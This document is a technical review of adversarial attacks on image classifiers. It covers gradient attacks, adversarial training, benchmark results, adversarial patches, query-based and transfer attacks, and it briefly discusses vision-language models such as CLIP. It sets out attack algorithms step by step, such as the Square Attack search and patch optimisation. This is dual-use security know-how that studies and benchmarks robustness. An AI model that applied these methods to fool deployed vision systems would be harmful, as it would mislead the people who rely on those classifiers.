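The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the error. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST digits with an ε of 0.25. A simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a type of neural network, mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the pixel range is a large change, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and people could still read them.

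The same paper introduced a fast form of adversarial training. Each training step attacks the current network, then trains it on both the clean and the altered pictures, with equal weight on each. This lowered the maxout network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random noise of the same maximum size. Moving each pixel value up or down by ε at random left the error rate under attack at 86.2%, and noise drawn evenly from between −ε and ε left it at 90.4%. Random noise rarely changes a picture in a direction that harms classification, so training on it gives little protection against deliberate attacks.

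The 17.9% applies only to an attack that takes a single step. Such an attack relies on the gradient at the original picture, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that gradients change considerably along the way. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

L is the error on the correct label, xₜ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size. Proj moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used a step size of 0.15ε and 20 steps for most white-box tests of this kind of attack. With ε = 8/255, each step is 1.2/255, so a pixel value reaches its limit after seven steps in one direction. It can move back during the remaining 13 steps if the gradient changes sign.

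The number of steps in an attack can greatly change the result. Wu and colleagues attacked a normally trained face classifier that correctly classified 98.9% of unaltered pictures. At ε = 4/255, seven steps reduced its accuracy to 13.6% and 20 steps to 1.7%. They also attacked a classifier adversarially trained up to ε = 8/255. At ε = 16/255, its accuracy was 31.5% after seven steps and 9.6% after 20. A defence can therefore look several times stronger than it is if its designers stop the attack early.

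Madry and colleagues built the standard form of adversarial training on this attack. They set it out as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner part is a search for the change δ that most increases the classifier f's loss on a picture x with correct label y. The outer part adjusts the weights θ of f to minimize that loss on average over the training pictures. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The method therefore provides no certificate of robustness, and researchers have to test the trained network with fresh attacks.

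### Robust accuracy on the standard benchmarks

Weak attacks make a defence look more robust than it is, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing toolkit, lists the four as two versions of projected gradient descent, an attack called FAB, and the Square Attack. The Square Attack uses only the classifier's scores, so it still works when a defence makes the gradients useless. Croce and Hein applied the test to more than 50 defended models and often found robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the published figure.

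RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers write in the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, that they also welcome results from attacks adapted to a particular defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the newest of which dates from 2024.

| Classifier | Test | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Source |
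|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% | RobustBench |
| Leader in late 2020 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 91.1% | 65.9% | RobustBench |
| Leader in 2026 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| Leader in 2026 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |

On both datasets, the attacks still make the best classifier mislabel about one in five of the pictures it labels correctly when they are unaltered. The ImageNet figure also has no matching certificate, because changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives a larger L2 norm than any Cohen and colleagues could certify on pictures of that size.

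Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a closely related design, and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison is rough because more than half of the defended models had no published counterpart with exactly the same design.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested additional RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at ε = 4/255. Eleven of them had robust accuracies between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Their accuracies were 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under projected gradient descent alone, so even a gradient attack with many steps misses some failures that AutoAttack's combined attacks find.

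*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, used weaker attacks than AutoAttack for its main results because AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy and so hardly distinguished between them. It also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect. Detectability matters for a system that screens its inputs, but it doesn't affect the measured accuracy within the stated ε.

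Further progress on CIFAR-10 may be slow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a study in which robustness rose with network size and the amount of synthetic training data but levelled off near 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people, so their original labels no longer fit. No RobustBench model has come close to 90%, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) calls the problem unsolved even on this small dataset.

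### A patch for any picture

Brown and colleagues trained their universal patch to maximize

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ], averaged over pictures x, locations l and transformations t.

The operator A rotates and scales the patch p according to t and pastes it into picture x at location l. The target label is ŷ. This method applies expectation over transformation, which means optimizing a change for its average effect over many simulated conditions.

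Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In one version, they trained a single patch on all five and averaged its success over them. In another, they trained and tested a patch on only one classifier. In a third, a transfer attack, they tested the patch on a classifier left out of its training. For every patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 randomly chosen test pictures. With 400 pictures, a measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

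The control was a photograph of a real toaster, pasted in the same way. This control matters because an image containing a toaster arguably deserves the label "toaster". The photograph was much less effective than optimized patches of the same size, so adding a toaster to the scene does not by itself explain the result.

The patches were fairly large. According to the summary in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), a patch had to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, and a disguised patch had to cover about 35%.

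### Two per cent of the picture

Karmon and colleagues wanted to find out how small a patch could be if nobody had to print it. They attacked one classifier, Inception v3, with a 42 × 42 pixel square in a 299 × 299 picture, just under 2% of the area. They placed the square near the corners to keep it off the main object. Their method raises the network's score for the target label while lowering the score of whichever label currently scores highest.

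The first patches were each made for one picture and one position. The classifier gave the target label in 91% of 110 trials, and in 79% it did so with at least 90% confidence. (Elsewhere the paper gives the second result as 75 of 100.) But shifting a patch by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence, and a patch moved to another picture failed unless a wide border of the old picture came with it. An attacker using such a patch must know the exact image file and control the patch's position to the pixel, which is not possible with a sticker in front of a camera.

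To remove this dependence, Karmon and colleagues trained patches on 100 pictures, changing the picture and position at each step. They made one patch for each of 14 target labels and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 other pictures.

| Result on new pictures | Valid pixel values | Unrestricted values |
|---|---|---|
| Target label comes first | 74.1% | 89% |
| Target label with at least 90% confidence | 28.3% | 43% |
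| Original label no longer comes first | 78.9% | 100% |

The right-hand column shows results for what the paper calls the "network domain", where values in the patch may fall below 0 or rise above 1. An ordinary image file cannot store such values, so the attacker would have to change the numbers after the software loads the picture and before they reach the network. Someone with that much access could often change the label directly. The relevant figure for the localized threat model is therefore 74.1%. The single-picture results above also used unrestricted values, so they overstate what an attacker could do with a valid image.

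Success with valid values also varied widely between labels. The patch for "baseball" received an average score above 0.9 on most types of picture, while the patch for "volcano" averaged no more than 0.49 on any type. Almost every patch did poorly on pictures of academic gowns. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small square can imitate a local texture more easily than an object defined by its overall shape, though they tested too few labels to be sure.

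### A patch that is also hard to see

The hard-to-see patch of Dutta and Zhang covers a much larger area, 14% of the picture. To choose its position, their method, IAP, gives each possible square the score

G = Σ J(i, j) / S(i, j), summed over the pixels in the square.

J is high where the classifier draws evidence for the correct label, and S is high where a person would notice a change. The method then adjusts the square in steps to raise the target label's probability and lower the correct label's. It always changes a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount.

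They compared IAP with four other attacks at the same patch size, with "toaster" as the target. One, masked projected gradient descent, works like the global attack but changes only the pixels inside the square, each by at most 16/255. Another, GDPA, uses a generative model to make each patch and blends it into the picture. The table gives targeted success on ImageNet for two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and VGG16) and two versions of the Swin transformer.

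| Attack | Limit on each pixel value | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Swin Tiny | Swin Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Valid range only | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Karmon and colleagues | Valid range only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| GDPA | Valid range, blended with the original | 93.7% | 89.2% | 83.7% | 85.1% |
| Masked projected gradient descent | 16/255 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 70.5% |
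| Dutta and Zhang (IAP) | Valid range, with a penalty for visible change | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

IAP has no norm bound. Its penalty discourages conspicuous changes but allows large ones, and Dutta and Zhang argue that a targeted attack needs some large changes. The bounded attack nevertheless did well on three of the four networks. By the linear calculation used earlier, changing 14% of the pixels by 16/255 has the same effect as changing all of them by about 2.3/255, and undefended networks have little resistance to a global change of that size.

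Despite its bound, the bounded attack left the patch looking less like the original than IAP did. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered square scored 0.90 to 0.98 under IAP and 0.79 to 0.81 under the bounded attack. But IAP is slow, taking about 19 seconds for one attack on Swin Base on a data-centre graphics processor. Smaller patches also worked less well.

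### Does a patch work by standing out?

Brown's group and Karmon's group disagree about why patches succeed. Brown and colleagues note that an ImageNet picture has one correct label even when it shows several objects, so a classifier must learn to pick out the most salient one. They argue that a patch is far more salient to the network than any real object.

Karmon and colleagues tested this idea by trying to undo the attack. They used gradient steps to change the whole of each patched picture until the classifier returned to the original label. They reasoned that if the patch dominated the network's decision, the largest changes should fall inside it. They then found the 42 × 42 window with the largest changes and checked whether it overlapped the patch at all. For patches with valid pixel values, the window overlapped the patch in 0.6% of cases when they ranked windows by their single largest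 change and in 5.4% when they ranked them by the sum of all changes. The figures were nearly the same when they steered the picture away from the target label instead.

A window placed at random in a 299 × 299 picture would overlap a corner patch of this size about 2.7% of the time. The first result is well below that rate, but the second is about double it, so the raw percentages overstate the evidence against salience.

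The two groups also measure different things. A gradient shows which further small changes would affect the score fastest, not what produced the score, and a patch that has already pushed the network to an extreme answer may leave only small gradients. The patch is the only difference between the two pictures, so it must have caused the new label, wherever the gradient-based corrections fall. Karmon and colleagues also report that their patches look like miniature versions of the target, with fur, eyes or beaks, which fits Brown's explanation fairly well.

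Dutta and Zhang examined the same question with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions supporting a label. The hottest point lay outside the patch in about 70% of their attacked pictures, but it moved onto the patch in their example of a patch made by Brown's method.

Their tests of patch defences support the same conclusion. Two of these defences, Jujutsu and digital watermarking, look for a patch in maps of the regions that matter most to the classifier. On ResNet-50, Jujutsu reduced the success rate of Brown's patch to 0% and Karmon's to 0.3%, but IAP still succeeded 99.8% of the time. With digital watermarking, the three patches succeeded 1.4%, 54.0% and 89.8% of the time, respectively. Patches made without regard to appearance therefore often stand out to the network, as Brown and colleagues proposed, but a patch can work without standing out, so a defence that relies on salience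 is easy to evade.

### Training against one attack and testing with the other

A classifier trained to resist small changes to every pixel might also resist patches, since both attacks exploit the same gradients. Wu and colleagues tested this with one classifier that recognizes the faces of ten people and another that recognizes American traffic signs. They compared L-infinity adversarial training and randomized smoothing with a new form of adversarial training based on local changes.

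The new method, defence against occlusion attacks, trains the classifier on pictures containing an adversarial rectangle. To make one, the program slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture to find the position where it raises the error most, then runs projected gradient descent inside that rectangle. Choosing the position first takes much less computing than optimizing a full patch at every position. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist a few positions.

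The table gives accuracy after attack. The stickers are simulated ones on stop signs, after 1,000 attack steps, and the patches follow Brown's method.

| Training | Stickers on stop signs | Patch on 5% of a face picture | Patch on 10% of a face picture | Patch on 10% of a sign picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| L-infinity, up to ε = 16/255 | 42.5% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 70.2% |
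| Randomized smoothing | 62.5% | 81.1% | 58.8% | 68.2% |
| Hostile rectangles | 90.5% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 88.4% |

(The smoothing row uses σ = 0.25 for the stickers and σ = 0.5 for the patches.)

L-infinity training helped moderately on traffic signs. On faces, every version that Wu and colleagues tried did worse than ordinary training against the 5% patch, and results against the 10% patch were mixed. Against simulated eyeglass frames, the best L-infinity classifier was less than 40% accurate under strong attacks, and it was less than 70% accurate on unaltered faces. Randomized smoothing was less than 20% accurate even under fairly weak attacks.

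Wu and colleagues considered two explanations: adversarial training had failed to produce robust networks at all, or it had made them robust only to the kind of change it included. Their other tests support the second. The face classifier trained up to ε = 16/255 kept 73.6% accuracy against a 20-step global attack at 8/255, while the undefended one fell to 0%.

The rectangle defence also has limits. Wu and colleagues trained it on rectangles covering about 10% of a face picture, and when the patch grew to 25%, accuracy dropped to 24% or 44%, depending on the rectangle's shape. The sticker results come from only 40 stop signs, so small differences in that column mean little, but the gap between 42.5% and 90.5% is too large to be due to chance.

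Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, ran a much broader but weaker test. They made ten patches, each targeting a different label and covering 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture. They applied the patches to 5,000 ImageNet pictures with random rotations and shifts, then tested 127 classifiers on the results. They had used only three of these classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet) to make the patches, so the attacks on the others were transfer attacks.

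Three classifiers with L-infinity or similar adversarial training lost 13 to 16 percentage points of accuracy but gave the attacker's chosen label in at most 0.5% of cases. Three ordinary classifiers lost 20 to 28 points and gave that label in 1.7% to 10.6% of cases. None of these six classifiers was used to make the patches. Adversarial training thus seems to have blocked the targeted attack almost completely while leaving many untargeted errors. The near-zero rate may not hold under a white-box attack, because the patches came from undefended networks and an attacker with the defended network's weights could tailor a patch to it. More training data also helped, as one classifier trained on a much larger collection of pictures, without adversarial training, lost only 6.4 points.

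There is less evidence on the reverse question of whether training against patches also protects against small changes to every pixel. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues tested the rectangle-trained classifiers only against eyeglasses, stickers and patches. There is little reason to expect much protection, because a classifier can learn to discount one suspicious rectangle while still adding up weak evidence from the rest of the picture, which the global attacker manipulates.

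In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) studied both threat models with the same classifiers and kept the defences separate. They redesigned traffic signs to make them harder to confuse, changing the symbols and their colours while training the classifier. For each of seven signs, their program tried five alternative symbols and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy. It then adjusted the colours by gradient steps to reduce the error on attacked pictures.

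The new signs raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet from 49.3% to 74.4% against global changes of up to 8/255. A separate set of signs, combined with Wu's rectangle training, raised robust accuracy from 67.5% to 83.9% against four simulated stickers covering about 5% of the picture. Accuracy on unattacked pictures improved in both cases. These gains come from computer-generated pictures of only seven signs, and changing real road signs would be slow and expensive.

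Shua and colleagues tested each redesign only against the attack it was meant for. They wrote that they knew of no defence that covered both threat models, and left the combination to future work. MultiRobustBench tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and *Auto-ART* reports that their accuracy under the worst of these was below random guessing. Attackers can also combine patches with noise. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) examined such attacks and found that neither standard data augmentation nor added noise during training easily made patch detectors robust.

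### Transformers and vision-language models

Most classifiers in the early experiments were convolutional networks, which build up a picture's features from small neighbouring areas. Vision transformers instead cut the picture into tiles and learn which tiles to relate to each other. Without special training, they are no safer from a white-box attacker, as the near-perfect success rates against the two Swin transformers show.

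With adversarial training, transformers perform about as well as the best convolutional networks. The ImageNet leader in Bunzel's comparison is a large Swin transformer. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a Swin transformer reached 53.1% robust accuracy and a modern convolutional network with fewer weights reached 53.6%. Three sizes of another transformer, XCiT, ranged from 43.1% to 49.6%. Size and training therefore seem to matter at least as much as the basic design.

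Vision-language models can also act as classifiers. The best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from pictures and their captions to judge how well a text fits a picture. To classify a photograph, a user supplies a list of possible labels and takes the one CLIP rates as the best fit, without training the model on those categories. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients through this comparison, as with any other classifier.

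Adversarial training works here too, but the choice of training data matters. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) compares ΔCLIP, which was adversarially trained on a wide range of pictures from the start, with models that were trained normally and then given a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet. The models in the second group did well on ImageNet but lost accuracy on other datasets. Two of them lost about 45 and 50 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs. On a dataset of cars, ΔCLIP's accuracy under attack was almost seven times that of the next best model. These tests used small changes to the whole picture, and the results for ordinary classifiers give little reason to assume that the protection extends to patches.

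Another proposed defence gives a vision-language model more computing time to reason about its answer and instructs it to resist manipulation. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that this had previously worked poorly even against weak attacks on images. The paper's own experiments suggest that the model first needs some robustness from training, because more robust models follow such instructions better on images an attacker has altered.

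## Digital experiments by attackers with limited knowledge

Without the weights, an attacker has to work from whatever the classifier returns, which may be a score for every label, only the winning label, or nothing. Each picture the attacker submits to the classifier is called a query. Chen and colleagues point out that each query may cost money and that a defender can treat a long run of similar pictures as a sign of fraud. Experimenters therefore report query counts along with success rates. The attackers in these experiments still edit the digital file, and most still know the exact picture.

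### Random search with the scores visible

Estimating a gradient from the scores, one pixel value at a time, takes about 150,000 queries for a 224 × 224 colour picture. Random search takes far fewer. The attacker's program makes a random change to the picture, submits it, and keeps the change only if the scores move in the attacker's favour.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built the global version, which later became part of AutoAttack. It tries to lower the margin

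L = f_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′),

where f_k is the score for label k and y is the correct label. Once L is negative, another label has won. The search runs as follows.

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe moves each colour channel by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the change throughout the square to +ε or −ε, again at random.
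3. Submit the new picture, and keep the square if L has fallen.
4. Repeat with smaller squares until L is negative or the queries run out.

With a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares in a 224 × 224 picture shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3. Almost every pixel value stays at the edge of its permitted range throughout, so the attack uses nearly all of the change it is allowed. Squares suit convolutional networks because the networks' early layers combine neighbouring pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions instead, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339.

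Those two averages are for ε = 0.05, or 12.75/255, which leaves visible traces. At that size, the starting stripes alone fooled a VGG network on at least half of the pictures. At 4/255, where the changes are imperceptible, the attack still succeeded on 99.7% of pictures for ResNet-50, 99.5% for VGG and 94.6% for Inception v3.

Attacks that don't use gradients can succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. One defence averages a classifier's outputs over many points around the image, and it seemed to keep 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet under projected gradient descent. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced that to 0.4% with the Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

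*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adapted the same search to patches, where it has to find both the position and the content of the patch. The search starts from random squares in extreme colours, and each query tests either a new square inside the patch or a shift of the whole patch to a nearby position. Making four content changes for every shift gave the best success rate or close to it.

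| Attack | Goal | Limit on the change | Network | Success | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | ε = 4/255 | VGG | 99.5% | 424 |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | ε = 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 652 |
| Sparse-RS | Any wrong label | 20 × 20 patch | VGG | 87.8% | about 1,070 |
| Sparse-RS | Any wrong label | 20 × 20 patch | ResNet | 79.5% | about 950 |
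| Square Attack | Chosen label | ε = 12.75/255 | Inception v3 | 100% | 4,584 |
| Sparse-RS | Chosen label | 40 × 40 patch | VGG | 72.7% | about 12,700 |
| Sparse-RS | Chosen label | 40 × 40 patch | ResNet | 55.6% | about 14,600 |

The published average query counts for the two methods are not comparable, because the Square Attack figures cover only successful attacks, while the Sparse-RS figures include failures. The last column roughly corrects for this by excluding failed patch attacks, assuming each used its full limit of 10,000 queries (50,000 for attacks aimed at a chosen label).

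The patch attacker does worse in every pairing but also has a smaller budget, so the table does not show that patches are harder to find by random search. By the linear calculation used for the certificates, a 20 × 20 patch can move a score about as far as a global change of 2/255, which is half the Square Attack's budget in that pairing. A 40 × 40 patch corresponds to about 8/255, while the Square Attack had 12.75/255.

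Comparing patch attacks with other patch attacks is safer. With access to the weights, an attacker using patches of the same sizes succeeded 98.3% of the time on VGG and 82.2% on ResNet when aiming for any wrong label, and 99.4% and 94.8% when aiming for a chosen one. Without the gradient, success rates were 3 to 11 percentage points lower for any wrong label and 27 to 39 points lower for a chosen one.

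### One pixel, and fifty

The best-known attack of this kind changes a single pixel. Brown and colleagues describe it as a white-box attack that fools classifiers on most CIFAR-10 images, but both parts of that description need correcting.

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) attacked classifiers using only the probabilities they return. They searched with differential evolution. The program keeps 400 candidates, each made up of a pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. In every round it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces its predecessor if it gets a better probability for the attacker. After at most 100 rounds, the best candidate becomes the attack.

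The high success rates, 63.5% to 72.9% on three networks, come from a version of CIFAR-10 published by the competition site Kaggle. Many of its pictures are blurred, rotated or already contain bad pixels, and Su and colleagues included pictures that the networks had already mislabelled before the attack. On the original test set, using only pictures that the networks had labelled correctly, changing one pixel was enough to fool them on 22.6% to 35.2% of the pictures. On ImageNet, the attack changed the label of 16.0% of the pictures for an older network, AlexNet, which assigned the wrong label an average probability of only 22.9%. The attack also needs many queries, on average 12,400 to 25,600 depending on the network.

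One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and the same share of a 224 × 224 picture is 50 pixels. Croce and colleagues let a search choose 50 separate pixels to change in pictures of the larger size. Within 10,000 queries, the error rate rose to 98.2% on VGG and 95.8% on ResNet-50. The better of two white-box attacks with the same limit reached only 87.0% and 81.2%. Gradients describe gradual changes, so they are a poor guide to the yes-or-no choice of whether to include a given pixel.

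Changing 50 pixels anywhere in the image therefore does more damage than changing the 400 adjacent pixels of the 20 × 20 patch. DorPatch uses the same freedom of placement against certified defences by scattering pieces of its patch across the image.

### Labels only

If the classifier returns only its winning label, random search from the original picture fails because almost every small change leaves the label the same. Attackers instead start with a picture that already has a wrong label and make it more like the original for as long as the label stays wrong. They measure progress by the size of the remaining difference, since they have no score to use.

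The standard example of a global change is the Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews. The attack starts from noise or a photograph of something else and moves towards the original image in small random steps, discarding any step that brings back the correct label. The result is a faint change to the whole picture.

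DevoPatch, the method of Chen and colleagues, applies the idea to patches. The attacker cuts a large rectangle from a photograph of another category and pastes it into the original picture at the same position. The search varies only two opposite corners of the rectangle, so it has to find four whole numbers, whereas a global attack has to find about 150,000 pixel values. The program keeps ten rectangles. It makes a new one by shifting the corners of the smallest by the difference between the corners of two others and adding a random step of at most one pixel. The new rectangle replaces the largest of the ten if it is smaller and still produces the wrong label.

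| Network | Area for any wrong label | Queries | Area for a chosen label | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.0% | 1,350 | 23.8% | 1,262 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 13.8% | 1,314 | 26.0% | 1,257 |
| MLP-Mixer | 14.8% | 1,337 | 25.5% | 1,275 |

DevoPatch succeeded on all 1,000 pictures for every network, but success is nearly guaranteed because the search starts from rectangles that already work and can fall back on one that covers almost the whole picture. The rectangle's area is more informative, and it shrinks slowly as the number of queries grows. On ResNet-152, a setting that used about 7,100 queries reduced the area to 6.9% of the picture when any wrong label counted as success.

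These patches are also less remarkable than their success rate suggests. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with rectangles of a single colour, such as white or blue. These had to cover 13.5% to 15.3% of the picture to produce a wrong label of any kind, not much more than the 10.0% needed with pieces of photographs. Much of the untargeted effect must therefore come from covering up the object. Plain rectangles almost never produced a label chosen by the attacker. A piece of a photograph from the target category may well show the target object when it fills a quarter of the picture, in which case the classifier's new answer is not clearly an error.

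Methods that depend on scores do much worse without them. Chen and colleagues tested the Sparse-RS patch search using only labels, which they converted into crude substitute scores, and patches of the same area that DevoPatch needed. The search made ResNet-152 give a wrong label for 55.4% of the pictures, but the attacker's chosen label for only 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues compared DevoPatch only with other patch attacks, so their query counts do not show whether patches need fewer queries than global changes at this level of access. Both kinds of attack can produce a wrong label immediately if a large enough change is allowed, and the attacker then uses queries to shrink it. A fair comparison would need an agreed way to convert between area and ε. DevoPatch converges after about 1,000 queries because it searches over only four numbers, but this leaves the attacker no control over what the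 patch contains, and the patch becomes large as a result.

### No answers at all

An attacker who cannot query the target must use a transfer attack, and the linear model shows why even a poor substitute can help. Suppose that the substitute's gradient has the right sign for only 55% of the pixel values. The other 45% of the changes then have the opposite of the intended effect, and if all weights have the same size, the total effect is 10% of the true gradient's. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, the true gradient has about 388 times the effect of random noise, so the substitute's gradient still has about 39 times the effect.

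Substitutes should do better than chance because they learn from similar photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues took one network, CaffeNet, and computed the shortest change that would give each of many pictures another label. Most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random change built from 100 such directions altered the label of nearly 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for a completely random change of the same L2 size. If different networks also share some of these directions, a change made for one will often work on another, but this is an inference because the experiment used only one network.

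The table compares how well several kinds of perturbation work on the network used to make them and on others.

| Perturbation | Goal | Same network | Different network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, universal, ε = 10/255 | Any change of label | 77.8–93.7% | 39.2–74.0% | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| 50 × 50 patch, universal | Chosen label | 94.9–99.6% | 0.0–3.3% | Croce and colleagues |
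| Patch made with gradients | Any wrong label | 100% | 5.3–21.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| Patch made with gradients | Chosen label | 100% | 0.0–0.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| Patch cut from a photograph | Any wrong label | 100% | 7.5–30.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Patch cut from a photograph | Chosen label | 100% | 10.4–20.3% | Chen and colleagues |

Global changes transfer much better than patches in these figures, but part of the gap comes from the attacks' different goals. An attack meant to cause any error only has to weaken the correct label, while one meant to produce "toaster" has to make an unknown network choose that label out of a thousand. The studies also used different networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues moved perturbations among six convolutional networks, some of them closely related, while Chen and colleagues moved patches between a convolutional network, a transformer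 and an MLP-Mixer, which have little in common. Perturbations made on VGG-19 worked on 73.5% of pictures for the very similar VGG-16, but on 53.6% for GoogLeNet. All six networks are old, so their results are weak evidence about transfer to current transformers.

The two kinds of patch in the table had the same positions and areas, so that comparison is better controlled. When the goal was a chosen label, patches made with gradients almost never transferred, while pieces of photographs transferred in 10% to 20% of cases. Optimization finds patterns that one network classifies as the target, whereas a photograph of the target contains features that any competent classifier should recognize.

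Brown and colleagues trained their transferred patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth, to make it less dependent on any one network. Such a patch has to use patterns that affect all four, which makes it more likely to work on the fifth. Even so, Croce and colleagues report that when it covered 5% of the picture, it succeeded about as rarely as their own transferred patches. The patches from Pintor's group also rarely produced the chosen label on networks that weren't used to make them.

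An attacker without a substitute network can query the target instead. Croce and colleagues ran their random search for a universal 50 × 50 patch directly on the target network, using only its scores. The patch produced the chosen label in up to 72.9% of cases on VGG and 30.4% on ResNet. Each of the 100,000 steps tests the patch on 30 pictures, so the search takes about 3 million queries. With that many queries, an attacker could run about 130 searches for single-picture patches on VGG. The universal patch is therefore worth this many queries only to an attacker who plans to use it many times or cannot know the picture in advance.

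### What it costs not to know the picture

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had full access to the weights but wanted a perturbation that would work on photographs they had never seen. Their program builds up a single perturbation as it goes through a set of training photographs. When the perturbation fails on a photograph, the program computes the smallest extra change that would make it succeed there, adds this to the perturbation and trims the result to the permitted size. It repeats this until the perturbation works on most of the set.

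With 10,000 training photographs and a limit of 10/255 on the change to each pixel, the perturbations changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of new ImageNet pictures, depending on the network. With only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, the perturbation still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a change of 10/255, about 4% of the pixel range, as often slightly perceivable.

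An attacker who knows the picture can succeed with a much smaller change than one who doesn't. The Square Attack, without access to the weights, had a 99.5% success rate on a VGG network at 4/255. The universal perturbation, computed with access to the weights, reached 78.3% at 10/255 on a slightly different version of the network. In this comparison, not knowing the picture multiplies the required ε by more than 2.5, and the true factor is probably far higher. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random change would need an L2 size of about 20,000, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, to alter the label of a typical picture. Their formula then gives a size of about 52 for the smallest deliberate change to a known picture. Their universal perturbation had a size of 2,000, which is nearly 40 times as large as the deliberate change and a tenth the size of the random one.

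Limited knowledge seems to weaken patch attacks less than attacks that change every pixel. In the experiments of Croce and colleagues, a white-box attacker who knew the picture and could choose the position reached the target label on ResNet 94.8% of the time with a 40 × 40 patch. A universal patch, pasted at random positions into unseen pictures, needed to be 50 × 50 to reach 94.9%, which raised the area from 3.2% to 5.0% of the picture, a factor of about 1.6. Karmon and colleagues found an even smaller difference when they fixed the area at 2% and left pixel values unrestricted. Patches made for one picture succeeded 91% of the time, and universal ones 89%. The image-specific attacks may not have been the best possible, in which case these comparisons understate the effect of limited knowledge.

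The formulas for the two kinds of allowed change suggest a reason for this. A global perturbation is added to the picture, so the network's input at each point depends on both, and the same perturbation can move the network's output in different directions for different pictures. A patch replaces the pixels it covers, so the early layers of a convolutional network receive the same input there, except near the patch's edges, whatever the rest of the scene contains. The later layers still combine the patch with its surroundings, which may be why Karmon's single-picture patches failed when moved to another picture.

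### Do patches need less knowledge?

Attackers make both patches and small changes to every pixel universal, so that they work on unseen pictures, by training them on many pictures. Patches appear to lose less effectiveness when the attacker does not know the picture. Not all patches are universal, however, and DevoPatch needs about 1,300 new queries for each picture.

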